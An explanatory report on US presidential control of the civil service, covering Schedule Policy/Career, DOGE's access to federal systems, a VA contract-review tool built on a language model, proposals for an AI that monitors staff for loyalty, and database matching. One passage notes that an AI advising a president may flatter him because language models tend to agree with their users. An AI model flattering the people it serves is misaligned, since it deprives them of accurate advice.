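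Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined Roberts in *Slaughter*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. Sotomayor noted that the Federal Reserve can fine banks up to a million dollars a day, and it is hard to see why the argument about accountability should cover the FTC's penalties but not the Fed's. The Fed's exception is easier to explain by history, or by caution about financial markets, than by the theory.

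### Career staff who can be dismissed at will

*Slaughter* was about the people at the top of agencies. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's language was broad enough to give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. Sotomayor had the same concern, since presidential control that reaches the "lowest officers" has no obvious limit. But the majority did not decide whether the president's control extends that far, and rulings going back to 1886 allow Congress to protect some lower officials from being fired.

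The administration had already acted on the broader reading. In July 2025 the Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey, a career prosecutor in Manhattan and the daughter of the FBI director Trump fired in 2017. The notice cited Article II and gave no reason related to her work. Her lawsuit, before federal district judge Jesse Furman in Manhattan, raised the question of whether the Constitution lets a president set aside the laws that protect career staff.

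Schedule Policy/Career achieves a similar result without relying on the Constitution. Civil service law exempts posts of a "policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character" from the usual protections against dismissal, and earlier governments had used the exemption for political appointees. In October 2020 President Trump ordered agencies to apply it to career staff as well, under the name Schedule F. Biden revoked the order, and Trump restored it under the new name on his first day back in office.

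The Office of Personnel Management's rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), published in February, puts this into effect. Agencies must still fill the posts on merit, but they can dismiss the people in them without the usual procedure. Those people cannot appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and they fall outside the main statutory protection for whistleblowers. The personnel office estimated that about 50,000 posts would eventually move, roughly 2 percent of the federal workforce. In early June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14410, which moved the first 8,000 or so. Agencies had one week to reclassify them, according to *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (Wagner, 2026).

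The Office of Personnel Management defends the rule on democratic grounds. It argues that presidents have to delegate hundreds of thousands of statutory provisions to career staff and cannot check that all those staff are following the priorities voters chose. Supervisors also report great difficulty in removing employees for poor work or misconduct. About 94 percent of the 40,500 public comments opposed the rule, but commenters are not a representative sample of the public, and many had a direct interest in the rule.

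The office's historical argument is better than critics usually acknowledge. The reformers who wrote the Pendleton Act left the government free to dismiss people because they thought a party would have little reason to empty a post it could not give to a supporter. Non-veteran employees did not get full appeal rights until the 1970s. But the reformers assumed that someone would have to fill the vacancy, which is no longer certain if software can do some of the work.

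Unions are challenging the policy in two courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) reports that the National Treasury Employees Union, which sued in Washington in January 2025, argues that the order exceeds the president's authority. The statute requires such exceptions to be "necessary", and one issue is whether courts can review the president's claim that they are. In March 2026 the judge gave the union 14 days to file a new complaint after an order that moved actual posts, so the 14 days began with the June order. Four unions and the group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility are suing together in Maryland.

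The government has prepared for these cases. Under the rule, the president moves each post instead of the personnel office, because courts have held that he is not an "agency" under the statute that lets them overturn arbitrary agency decisions. The government also interprets the exemption broadly: its guidance covers people who view or circulate unpublished policy proposals, which could include staff who make no decisions.

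### A model of the president

A president can have the power to dismiss employees without knowing what they are doing. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that AI could provide that knowledge. He starts from the claim that the real limit on presidents has always been practical, because one person cannot supervise almost three million employees in some 400 agencies, whatever the Constitution allows. In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that "nothing will happen" when his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, gave orders from the Oval Office.

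Rozenshtein's argument starts with monitoring. Federal email and messaging systems are centrally managed, and employees have few privacy rights in what they write at work, so a language model could read nearly all of it. He notes that DOGE used a language model to classify replies to a mass email offering staff a way to resign, and that software that can assess whether someone's job is essential could also assess whether an employee's messages sound loyal.

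Next, the White House would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, giving more weight to recent ones. Rozenshtein calls it "TrumpGPT". Officials would have to submit their memos and recommendations to the model, which would flag whatever did not fit the president's views. Presidents have time for perhaps 20 or 30 issues, but the model could produce a presidential "opinion" on the rest. If an agency proposed a rule on wetlands permits, the model would compare the draft with what the president had said about energy. To keep the model accurate, aides would show the president a sample of its decisions and correct it when he disagreed.

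Rozenshtein offers this as a warning to supporters of unitary executive theory. He suggests that if all executive power belongs to the president, the one official the whole nation elects, it is hard to object to a system that applies the president's preferences to millions of decisions. He thinks this conclusion is absurd and that the theory needs rethinking.

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, questioned Rozenshtein about it on the day the Supreme Court heard *Slaughter*. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn what a president wants. He gave the example of a September 2025 military attack on a suspected drug boat near Venezuela, in which a commander ordered a second strike. Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein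 thought Trump would have approved, as long as it caused no bad publicity. If a close observer of the president disagrees with the president's own account of his wishes, a model trained on his public statements will have difficulty predicting them too.

Rozenshtein replied that the model only has to beat the alternative, a long chain of people who each misunderstand or resist the one above. He expected it to help least with famous decisions and most in obscure offices where no political appointee is paying attention. But the president has also said the least about what those offices handle. If the president has never thought about organic food labels, he has no preference for the model to match, and officials would have to treat the model's extrapolation as his answer.

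Checking a sample would not fix this. Suppose the president reviews 20 decisions a week, or about 1,000 a year, and one decision in 10,000 concerns food labels (both figures are invented). He would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing even one of those in a year. He would notice if the model were wrong about everything, but he would probably miss errors that affected only food labels.

Goldsmith also asked why central control would be bad, given that voters elect the president and nobody elects the bureaucracy. The case for central control is strong for some kinds of decision. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study by three law professors, found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had a 5 percent chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88 percent chance before another in the same building, a difference no voter chose. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that a model to score every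 asylum application would already be easy to build, and that a president could tune it to refuse or accept nearly everyone. Such a model would end the differences between judges, but it would also let one person change every applicant's chances overnight.

Rozenshtein answered that people should imagine the same system in the hands of a president they dislike. Goldsmith pointed out that this is an objection to the unitary executive itself, and Rozenshtein largely agreed that the argument depends on what one thinks of that theory. But AI does add a further problem, because a model trained to detect disagreement with the president would flag a memo warning that his order is illegal in the same way as one that merely criticizes the policy. Goldsmith suggested assuming that the AI obeys the law, but Rozenshtein replied that nobody yet knows how to ensure that it does.

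Monitoring could change what officials do even if the model is mediocre. In the 2017 survey of Brazilian officials, easier dismissal and closer supervision were both associated with less willingness to sabotage. Schedule Policy/Career makes dismissal easier, and Rozenshtein's system would make supervision closer. Together they would probably reduce the hidden resistance that is hardest to defend, but officials who are afraid to sabotage an order may also be afraid to object to it openly.

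### Who decides what the president sees?

Jason DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, disagrees with Rozenshtein. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), he argues that a president would gain more from pulling the agencies' information up to a single system in the Oval Office than from pushing his views down into the agencies. The president would talk to one program, which would draw on separate AI agents for areas such as defence, the Treasury and diplomacy, each with access to its own classified and public data. DiNapoli imagines John F. Kennedy consulting it during the Cuban missile crisis, after hearing from his advisers.

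Few of the government's rules on AI would apply to a president who used AI to control the bureaucracy, because most of them come from presidential orders or agency directives, which do not bind the president himself. DiNapoli expects some limits from the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches of people's private information, and from the law that requires presidents to keep records. Courts might also have to decide how far a president may defer to an AI system before he has stopped doing his job.

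This version requires less of the technology than Rozenshtein's, because the president would give his views himself and the system would not have to predict them. It also fits the history better. Goldsmith noted that presidents since at least Franklin Roosevelt have tried to draw decisions into the White House, and he had no doubt that AI would help them extract and analyse what the agencies know. The two designs would also work together, since a president who can see what his agencies are doing can better correct them.

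But a president who relies on a summary depends on whoever produces it. *The Chancellor Trap*, a paper on AI and administration, argues that control passes to whoever filters the information. If three million employees each wrote one document a week and the system passed on only one in 10,000, the president would still receive more than 40 a day. Somebody has to decide which 40, and a change in the ranking too small for the president to notice could keep him from seeing anything on a whole subject.

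The problem of people acting in a president's name without his knowledge predates AI. After Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke in October 1919, his wife Edith and his doctor largely controlled which papers and visitors reached him. Four months later, the Postmaster General removed a postmaster, Frank Myers, officially at Wilson's direction. Wilson may have known little or nothing about the dismissal, which led to the Supreme Court ruling that established a president's power to remove executive officials.

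The information can also be distorted before it reaches the filter. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma" in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998): the more a ruler frightens people, the less they tell him about what they really think. Federal employees who know that a model is checking their memos for loyalty will learn to write memos that pass. Even if the president had a complete and up-to-date account of what his staff wrote, it would reflect what they believed he wanted to hear. DiNapoli adds that the AI itself may flatter him, since language models tend to agree with their users.

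AI could weaken career staff without giving the president all of their power. Some would go to the aides who choose the training data, set the thresholds and pick the samples, and some to the contractors who maintain the system. These people would be fewer than the officials they displace, and most would be closer to the president. That would make them easier to control, but each would also have more influence if the president wasn't watching.

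A president can quickly dismiss an aide who hides things from him, but an automated system is harder to remove once the staff who used to do its work have left. In the 2020s, the IRS still kept individual Americans' tax records on a system it had built in the 1960s, despite decades of attempts to replace it. Such old software limits a president because new policies have to wait until someone can reprogram it. A language model that takes instructions in ordinary English would be just as hard to remove but much easier to redirect, so a new president might well keep his predecessor's system.

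All this assumes that the government could build such a system. In a conversation with Goldsmith in December 2025, Rozenshtein said that AI agents could work alone for five to fifteen minutes, and that managing the executive branch would take agents able to plan over days or months. A year later, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the technology is moving in the direction he expected. Goldsmith doubted that the government had the competence to build the system within three to five years. Rozenshtein accepted that for the complete version, but thought that narrow uses such as asylum scoring would come much sooner, and that even a 10 percent increase in a president's power would be a very large change.

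Their closest example was DOGE. Goldsmith said it sent people from the White House into an agency to extract information, which the White House could then use to impose its orders. He noted that most of the work still depended on people. Rozenshtein called the attempt "very abortive" and said he did not know how far its AI analysis of staff emails had got.

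## What did DOGE do inside US agencies in 2025?

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Only Congress can create a federal department, so he renamed an existing White House technology unit, the US Digital Service, as the US DOGE Service. Its administrator reported to the White House chief of staff. The order, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), required every agency head to form a DOGE team of at least four people. As far as the law allowed, agencies also had to give DOGE "full and prompt access" to all their unclassified records and computer systems.

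The billionaire Elon Musk ran the effort in practice until he left at the end of May, although the White House told a court that he was only an adviser with no formal authority. It was also unclear whether the teams worked for DOGE or for the agencies. Tom Krause, who led the Treasury team, said he was a Treasury employee, but he took "high-level policy direction" from DOGE, according to *Opinion and Order* (Vargas, 2025), a ruling by a federal judge in New York. The distinction matters because privacy law lets an agency show personal records to its own employees if they need them for their work. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a judge in a case about the labour and health departments still could not settle whose employees the DOGE staff were.

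Officials who insisted on the usual procedures soon lost their posts or were put on leave. At the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most foreign aid, senior security officials refused to let DOGE staff into its systems because the staff lacked security clearances. The administration put those officials on leave, according to Fortune (2025). Michelle King, the acting head of the Social Security Administration, lost that post after she said she would follow established procedures before sharing records. The Economic Policy Institute's *Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) illegally accesses federal government systems*, a critical account, says that her replacement was a lower-level employee who had boasted of bypassing those procedures to help DOGE. In late February, 21 technologists from the old Digital Service resigned together.

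### The Treasury's payment system

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes about 88 percent of federal payments, worth $5.46 trillion a year. Other agencies decide whom to pay and certify the payments. The bureau then checks the payment files and sends them to the Federal Reserve. Anyone who could block payments there could cut off a programme without the cooperation of the agency that runs it.

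In January 2025 the DOGE team asked the Treasury to hold back USAID payments. David Lebryk, a career official then serving as acting secretary, replied that he did not believe the Treasury had "the legal authority to stop an authorized payment certified by an agency". He suggested that the State Department rescind the payments itself. Krause responded that Lebryk might be taking a legal risk if he did not comply, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. The administration put Lebryk on leave, sources told the Washington Post, and he announced his retirement on 31 January. By that evening the new secretary, Scott Bessent, had approved the team's access, according to KVIA.

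Lebryk had much in common with Johnnie Walters, the IRS commissioner who put Nixon's list in his safe after his superior told him to do nothing with it. But Lebryk's new superior gave DOGE what it wanted.

The Treasury said the team was there to study the efficiency of the payment system. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of DOGE, cites an email reported by The New York Times in which the department's chief of staff wrote that the team needed access so it could pause USAID payments. *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates the executive for Congress, describes both purposes. The Treasury had approved one project on payment processes and another to flag foreign aid payments for the State Department to review. The second project was closer to what Lebryk had suggested than to the original request.

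Only two DOGE employees had access to the system. Krause had no account but could ask staff to show him anything, so the bureau has no list of what he saw. The other, software engineer Marko Elez, could view, copy and print data from three systems. For about a day the bureau mistakenly let him change data in one of them, but GAO found no evidence that he did. He also sent unencrypted payment information to another agency's DOGE team, potentially exposing the personal details of more than 350 people, according to the *Letter to Treasury re GAO DOGE Access Report* (2026).

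On 8 February a judge temporarily blocked the team's access. Judge Vargas extended the block two weeks later, but declined to forbid DOGE from developing an automated way to halt payments. In May she allowed more DOGE staff to have access if they had the required training and vetting, according to Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*.

DOGE did not need AI for any of this. Two people could get access to so much because the government already ran most of its payments through one set of computers.

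### Two emails to the whole workforce

On 28 January the Office of Personnel Management emailed federal employees a resignation offer with the subject line "Fork in the Road", which Musk had also used at Twitter in 2022. Employees who agreed to resign by 6 February could stop working and keep their pay until the end of September. About 75,000 accepted, and later rounds brought the total to about 154,000.

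On 22 February a second email asked employees to list about five things they had done in the past week. Musk posted that he would treat silence as a resignation. Several agencies, including the FBI, told their staff not to reply, and two days later the personnel office said that replying was voluntary. NBC News then reported that DOGE planned to use a language model to judge from the replies whose work was essential. Rozenshtein linked this plan to the resignation offer, but NBC's report was about the second email. Musk called the email a check on whether employees had a pulse. Nobody has publicly traced a dismissal to the model's output. The personnel office ended the weekly emails in August.

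If a million people replied each week and each reply took one minute to read, reading them all would take more than 400 people working full time. AI would have greatly reduced this work, though DOGE may or may not have used it.

Scott Kupor, the director of the personnel office, said in November that about 317,000 employees had left the government in 2025 and 68,000 had joined. That is a net loss of about 249,000, or roughly a tenth of the civilian workforce outside the Postal Service. *Zero savings and 300,000 lost jobs later, DOGE is officially dead* (Gruenberg, 2026) therefore uses a figure closer to the number who left than to the net loss. Most of those who left resigned or retired, often under pressure.

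Agencies soon tried to bring back some of the staff they had cut. In February the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, dismissed more than 300 employees and within days reversed all but 28 of the dismissals. The Associated Press reported in September that the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, had asked hundreds of former staff to return after about seven months on paid leave. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the cycle of dismissals and offers to return badly damaged morale, according to KFF Health News' *DOGE Has Been Disbanded, Feds Say*.

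### The contract tool at Veterans Affairs

The best-documented use of AI by DOGE was at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals. In late February Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, started at the department on 17 March. By the next day he had finished the first version of a tool to review contracts, using AI to help write the code. ProPublica obtained the program and the list of contracts it marked, and published a separate analysis of the tool's instructions.

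The program gave the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words, to a language model twice, first to extract details such as the contract's number and value, and then to classify the contract as "munchable" or not. "Munchable" was Lavingia's word for a contract the department could cancel. He instructed the model to spare anything that directly supported patient care, and to mark as munchable any diversity programmes, unnecessary consultants and work that the department's own staff could easily do. But the instructions did not define a diversity programme or explain which consultants were necessary.

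The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were in a public database. The model marked internet service for VA offices as munchable on the grounds that it was several steps removed from patient care. ProPublica found that it also marked a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. The model had found none of the details it was looking for in that contract, and marked it on the grounds that nothing showed it was essential.

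A better model would have fixed some of this. OpenAI already had models that could read more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the department had under contract. The test itself was a bigger problem, because even a model that read every word could label internet service as not direct patient care. ProPublica also found that every clarification DOGE added to the instructions in response to an earlier error dealt with the model marking too few contracts.

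The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable." Lavingia gave VA employees the list, with those contracts at the top, and said nobody cancelled one without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The department said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall, after several rounds of review by its own staff. ProPublica found at least two dozen of the cancelled contracts on Lavingia's list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. That does not prove the tool caused those cancellations, and many employees could not tell who had made the final decisions.

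The department had also begun cancelling contracts before Lavingia arrived. February emails described by The Philadelphia Inquirer show that the cancellations had already alarmed staff. One employee recalled having only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited each defence to 255 characters. The decision-makers may have had other information, but a rushed human review can be as unreliable as one by a badly instructed model.

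Lavingia said the 30-day deadline made manual review impossible, but about 80 people could have read the same opening pages of all 76,000 VA contracts in a month, at ten minutes per contract. The department had nearly 500,000 employees. Many would have known what a ceiling lift was, and some might have objected.

### What did DOGE save?

Before the 2024 election, Musk had talked of cutting at least $2 trillion from the federal budget. DOGE eventually claimed $215 billion in savings, far short of its original goals (Mion, 2026, *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*). The contracts, grants and leases listed on its website accounted for about $110 billion of that.

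DOGE said it calculated the savings on a contract by subtracting what the agency had committed so far from the most the contract could cost. Suppose a contract allows spending of up to $10 million and the agency has committed $4 million. DOGE would count $6 million as saved, even if the agency had never planned to spend it.

GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that $27.4 billion of the $61 billion DOGE claimed in contract savings came from contracts that nobody had terminated. One of them provided computer support at military clinics. DOGE had agreed to keep it but still listed $1.7 billion in savings. In another case, the Air Force cut more than $28 million from a contract, then gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract for the same work without inviting other bids.

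Some of the savings were real. GAO examined 21 defence and health contracts in detail and found that agencies had released $77.8 million they had previously committed. About $50 million of this came from a COVID-19 testing contract for which DOGE had claimed no savings. Politico, in an analysis excerpted on The Jackpot, concluded that DOGE had saved less than 5 percent of what it claimed. A White House spokesman told Politico that officials had "rigorously scrubbed" all the numbers. DOGE did not answer GAO's questions, and GAO could not verify the calculations behind 96 percent of the savings DOGE claimed from grants.

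In November 2025 Kupor told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed (*Exclusive-DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter*, 2025). He then posted that DOGE might have no central leadership but that its principles "remain alive and well". Legal Insurrection's *DOGE Dissolves, Efficiency Mandates Remain in Washington* used this point to defend DOGE. Two federal employees told Fortune in December that DOGE's work was continuing. The temporary organisation that Trump set up inside the DOGE Service ended on schedule on 4 July 2026, but his order did not abolish the service or withdraw its access to agency systems.

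### Did DOGE need AI?

The administration presented DOGE as a way to make the bureaucracy answer to voters. In *Implementing The President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Workforce Optimization Initiative* (White House, 2025), Trump promised to restore accountability by removing "waste, bloat, and insularity". Krause could cite GAO reports that had long criticised the government for being poor at spotting fraudulent payments. The VA called its contract review a "commonsense precedent", and a president is entitled to review the purpose of 76,000 contracts.

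Salvaggio (2025) criticized DOGE's use of AI in *Anatomy of an AI Coup*, arguing that AI only had to look like a plausible replacement for officials long enough to justify removing them, whether or not it did their work well. Michael Karanicolas, a law professor, worried in The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* that agencies were losing the experts who could tell when an automated system was wrong. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* found few successful automations and blamed the aims of the people in charge more than the technology. It argued that the same tools could have shortened the wait for disability benefits.

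Later events only partly support what Salvaggio wrote in February 2025. Musk did claim that AI could replace much of the workforce, but most of the employees who left did so through resignation offers, retirements and layoffs, which did not depend on AI working or even seeming to work. Staff also used ChatGPT to help choose humanities grants to cancel, and DOGE built a tool to find regulations to repeal. In the VA case, AI mainly sped up DOGE's work by letting one engineer produce in days a list that would otherwise have taken a large team, although employees still had to review it.

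Lavingia's program could also write a reason for every contract it marked, even when it had no information about the contract. Peterson argued that an executive trying to misuse an agency quietly would need many officials to write consistent reasons for their actions.

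## What can the executive do once government databases are joined?

Lavingia's program could process 76,000 contracts in days because one department held them all. Records about people are more scattered. The IRS has a person's income and address, the Social Security Administration has her date and place of birth, and her state has her voter registration. Anyone in the executive who wants to combine these records has to ask each agency, and an official there can refuse. If an AI agent had access to all of them, it could compile a file on almost anybody within minutes, and the person running it would not have to ask for permission.

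### Why the records were separate

In the mid-1960s, Lyndon Johnson's administration proposed a national data bank. Congress responded with years of hearings on computers and privacy, and in December 1974, four months after Nixon resigned, it passed the Privacy Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that is suing the government over several of the programmes described below, traces the act to Johnson's proposal.

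Under the Privacy Act, an agency may not disclose a record about someone without her written consent unless one of thirteen exceptions applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Act Lawsuits and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE)* (2025) explains the two that matter most here. The "need to know" exception covers an agency's own employees, such as a Social Security clerk who opens a file to correct a pension. The "routine use" exception lets an agency pass records to outsiders if the use is compatible with the agency's reason for collecting them and the agency has published a notice describing that use. Agencies write these notices themselves, so an executive that wants to share more data can start by rewriting them.

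In 1988 Congress added rules for data matching, which means comparing records in separate databases to find the same person or a discrepancy. Two agencies that want to match records for a benefit programme must sign an agreement setting out the purpose, the legal authority and the records involved, and an internal board must approve it, so several officials have to agree to each match. An agency generally may not cut off someone's benefits because of a match until it has checked the information independently and given them a chance to dispute it.

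The Privacy Act is hard to enforce. Someone whose records an agency unlawfully discloses can sue for damages of at least $1,000, but only if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully. She cannot use the act to get a court order stopping the disclosure. Most of the groups that sued over DOGE therefore relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions if they are final and the plaintiff has no other adequate remedy. The government replied that damages under the Privacy Act were an adequate remedy. The Privacy Act also protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, which leaves out most other immigrants.

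On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos". It told agency heads to give officials he designates access to all unclassified records, remove internal guidance that hindered sharing, and review their Privacy Act notices. It also called for "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The order applies only as far as the law allows, so it left the limits on the Privacy Act's exceptions in place. But it made sharing the default, and officials now needed a reason to refuse. The Agriculture Department asked states for personal data on millions of people who receive food aid, although EPIC says a lawsuit made the department back down temporarily.

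### Fraud that nobody sees in one database

Keeping government databases separate also costs money. During the pandemic, the government lent hundreds of billions of dollars to businesses, often without checking applicants' details against Social Security's records. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of inspectors general, reported in 2023 that applicants had used about 69,000 questionable Social Security numbers to obtain $5.4 billion. Checking against those records could have flagged the applications before the government paid out the money.

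The Treasury could not use Social Security's full list of deaths until December 2023, when it gained access for three years. It said it prevented or recovered $31 million in improper payments in the first five months. GAO estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. That estimate is very uncertain, but even the lower figure is more than DOGE ever claimed to have saved.

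Matches like these can be narrow. To check a loan application, the lending agency sends a name, a birth date and a number, and Social Security's computer returns a yes or a no, so nobody has to copy or browse the whole file. The administration told the courts that DOGE could not work effectively under tight restrictions. That is plausible for some kinds of fraud, because an analyst looking for an unnoticed pattern can't say in advance which records he will need. But the same argument would justify access to almost anything.

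### The Social Security case

The Social Security Administration has information on nearly everyone in the country, including earnings and medical records. When its DOGE team sought access in early 2025, two unions and a retirees' group sued. *Supreme Court allows DOGE team to access Social Security systems* (Whitehurst, 2025) reports that Ellen Hollander, a federal judge in Maryland, found the team was on a "fishing expedition" based on "little more than suspicion" of fraud. She still let trained and vetted staff use anonymous data, and see more if they explained a specific need.

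Other judges read "need to know" more generously. In a related case about the Treasury, the Education Department and the personnel office, a federal appeals panel doubted anyone could show that DOGE staff did not need the records, because the staff's responsibilities were so "broad and open-ended". On that reasoning, vaguer instructions from the president would justify giving his staff more records, and an exception that lets a clerk open one file could cover whole databases.

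The full appeals court left Hollander's limits in place, but on 6 June 2025 the Supreme Court suspended them in an unsigned order with almost no explanation. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, writing that the government had shown neither a need for the data nor any interest in following the existing safeguards. The appeals judges who had sided with the government noted that there was no evidence of "targeted snooping" by the team.

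In August 2025 Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, filed a whistleblower complaint alleging that DOGE staff had copied the agency's master file of Social Security numbers to a cloud server without independent security oversight. The file contains information people give when they apply for a number, such as their place of birth and their parents' names. The agency denied his allegations, and he resigned within days. The next month, staff working for Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, published a report citing an internal risk assessment that put the chance of a breach with "catastrophic" effects at 35 to 65 percent. The report did not show that such a breach had happened.

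On 16 January 2026 the Justice Department told Hollander that six statements the government had made to her were wrong. Five came from declarations by Social Security officials and one from the department's own brief, according to the law professor Steve Vladeck's *Bonus 203* (2026). Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026) reported that two members of the team had secretly talked with a political advocacy group about matching Social Security data with state voter rolls. The group wanted to find voter fraud and overturn election results in some states.

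One of the two had signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with the group in March 2025. The Social Security Administration later told the Senate Finance Committee that the signer was its acting chief information officer, whose job included protecting the data. The agency referred both employees for investigation under the Hatch Act, which bars federal employees from using their jobs for political activity. ABC News' *2 DOGE staffers at Social Security agency may have violated Hatch Act* (2026) reported that it remained unclear whether any data had reached the group.

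The agency learned of the agreement only in November 2025, during an unrelated review of its records, according to a press report republished by Rep. Larson's office. That was five months after the Supreme Court's order. Vladeck argues that the justices should not have overruled Hollander on such a limited factual record. The justices could not have known about the agreement, which supports his argument, because Hollander's limits would have protected the data while the facts came out.

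The agency says its new leadership, in office since May 2025, has tightened controls. The Finance Committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat jointly asked for more details in January 2026. Judge Hollander has since allowed the plaintiffs to demand documents and testimony about whether DOGE disobeyed her orders. Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says* reports that she refused to halt this discovery.

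Other courts have struggled to find out what happened. In the case about the labour and health departments, Judge John Bates wrote that he had "little knowledge" of what DOGE did there after mid-March 2025. Bloomberg Law reported that the departments would not say how many DOGE staff they employed, although the health department had given those staff access to Medicare patients' clinical information.

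In October 2026 a federal court in New York ruled that the Office of Personnel Management had broken the law by disclosing millions of employees' records to DOGE. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, announced the win in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026). The ruling came twenty months after the plaintiffs sued, and the court has yet to decide on a remedy. The plaintiffs still want DOGE to delete any copies it has, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). It is much harder for a court to establish how many copies exist than to order an agency to close an account.

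### Tax addresses and the list of the dead

Tax records have had stronger protection since 1976, when Congress reacted to Nixon's attempts to misuse them. The IRS may not share a return or even an address with another agency unless a statute specifically allows it. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed an agreement to share addresses under an exception for criminal investigations. The administration reasoned that an immigrant who ignores a final deportation order commits a crime, so investigators could ask the IRS for his address. Melanie Krause, the acting IRS commissioner, resigned after the agreement.

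Immigration and Customs Enforcement then asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied addresses for about 47,000. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, blocked further sharing. She found that the IRS had not enforced the exception's requirement that investigators provide the taxpayer's address with their request. That requirement makes sense as a limit on investigators who already know whom they are looking for, but immigration officers mainly wanted to find out where people lived. Like Nixon's IRS commissioner Randolph Thrower, opponents of the agreement feared it would reduce tax revenue. The IRS had long encouraged immigrants without legal status to pay taxes by promising not to pass on their details.

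Also in April 2025, the Social Security Administration added more than 6,000 living immigrants to its database of dead people. The White House wanted to encourage them to leave the country. Most had lost temporary permission to stay. Banks, employers and other agencies check the list, so a living person on it may be unable to use a bank account, work legally or receive benefits. The Washington Post reported that security guards removed a senior technology executive from his office after he objected.

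Changing one field in a single database did what would otherwise have required separate decisions by banks, employers and benefit offices. None of them had to know why a name was on the list, or agree with the reason. The government had long used the list to stop payments to dead people, and the same links that make it useful against fraud made this possible.

### A citizenship check for every voter

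States and counties keep the voter rolls in the United States, so the executive has no national list. In March 2025 the president ordered DHS to help states check voters' citizenship. DHS did this by expanding a system called SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), which Congress created in 1986 to check whether immigrants were eligible for benefits.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes the expansion of DHS's SAVE system. SAVE had mainly searched immigration records, usually for one person at a time, using an identification number issued by DHS. It ordinarily could not confirm that someone born in the United States was a citizen. The expanded version also searches Social Security records, can confirm the citizenship of most native-born citizens, and accepts whole voter rolls at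 once.

A state uploads names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. DHS sends them to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether each detail matches its records and whether those records show the person to be a citizen, foreign-born or dead. DHS then gives the state a result and may tell it to contact anyone whose citizenship DHS cannot confirm. If the state supplied only part of a number and the agency finds a match, DHS receives the full number and keeps it in its own records.

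The Justice Department has also demanded unredacted voter rolls from the states, with driver's licence or partial Social Security numbers, and has sued more than twenty states that refused. It says it wants to ensure that states follow federal law on keeping the rolls accurate. In January 2026 a federal judge dismissed the suit against California, and the department appealed. Many other states gave DHS their rolls willingly. By the summer, SAVE had checked more than 67 million registered voters, mostly in Republican-led states, according to Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid to revive DHS*.

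### How often a match is wrong

Even an accurate test can be wrong about most of the people it flags if what it looks for is rare. Suppose 20,000 of 200 million registered voters are ineligible, and a test finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of eligible voters. The test is right about 99.9 percent of all voters, but it flags about 200,000 eligible voters along with the 20,000 ineligible ones, so only about 9 percent of the people it flags are ineligible.

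An earlier matching program, Crosscheck, did worse. Kansas ran it to find people registered in more than one state by comparing first names, last names and birth dates, but many different people share all three. If 1,000 voters have the same first and last name and their birth dates are spread evenly over sixty years, about 23 of the almost 500,000 possible pairs will share a full birth date by chance.

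In "One Person, One Vote" (2020), a study of the program, Sharad Goel and colleagues estimated that about one in 4,000 voters cast two ballots in the 2012 presidential election. The true number may be lower, because clerks sometimes record a vote under the wrong name. One proposal was to use the matches to remove the older of two registrations with the same name and birth date. In the states where Goel and colleagues could also compare Social Security numbers, this could have impeded about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented.

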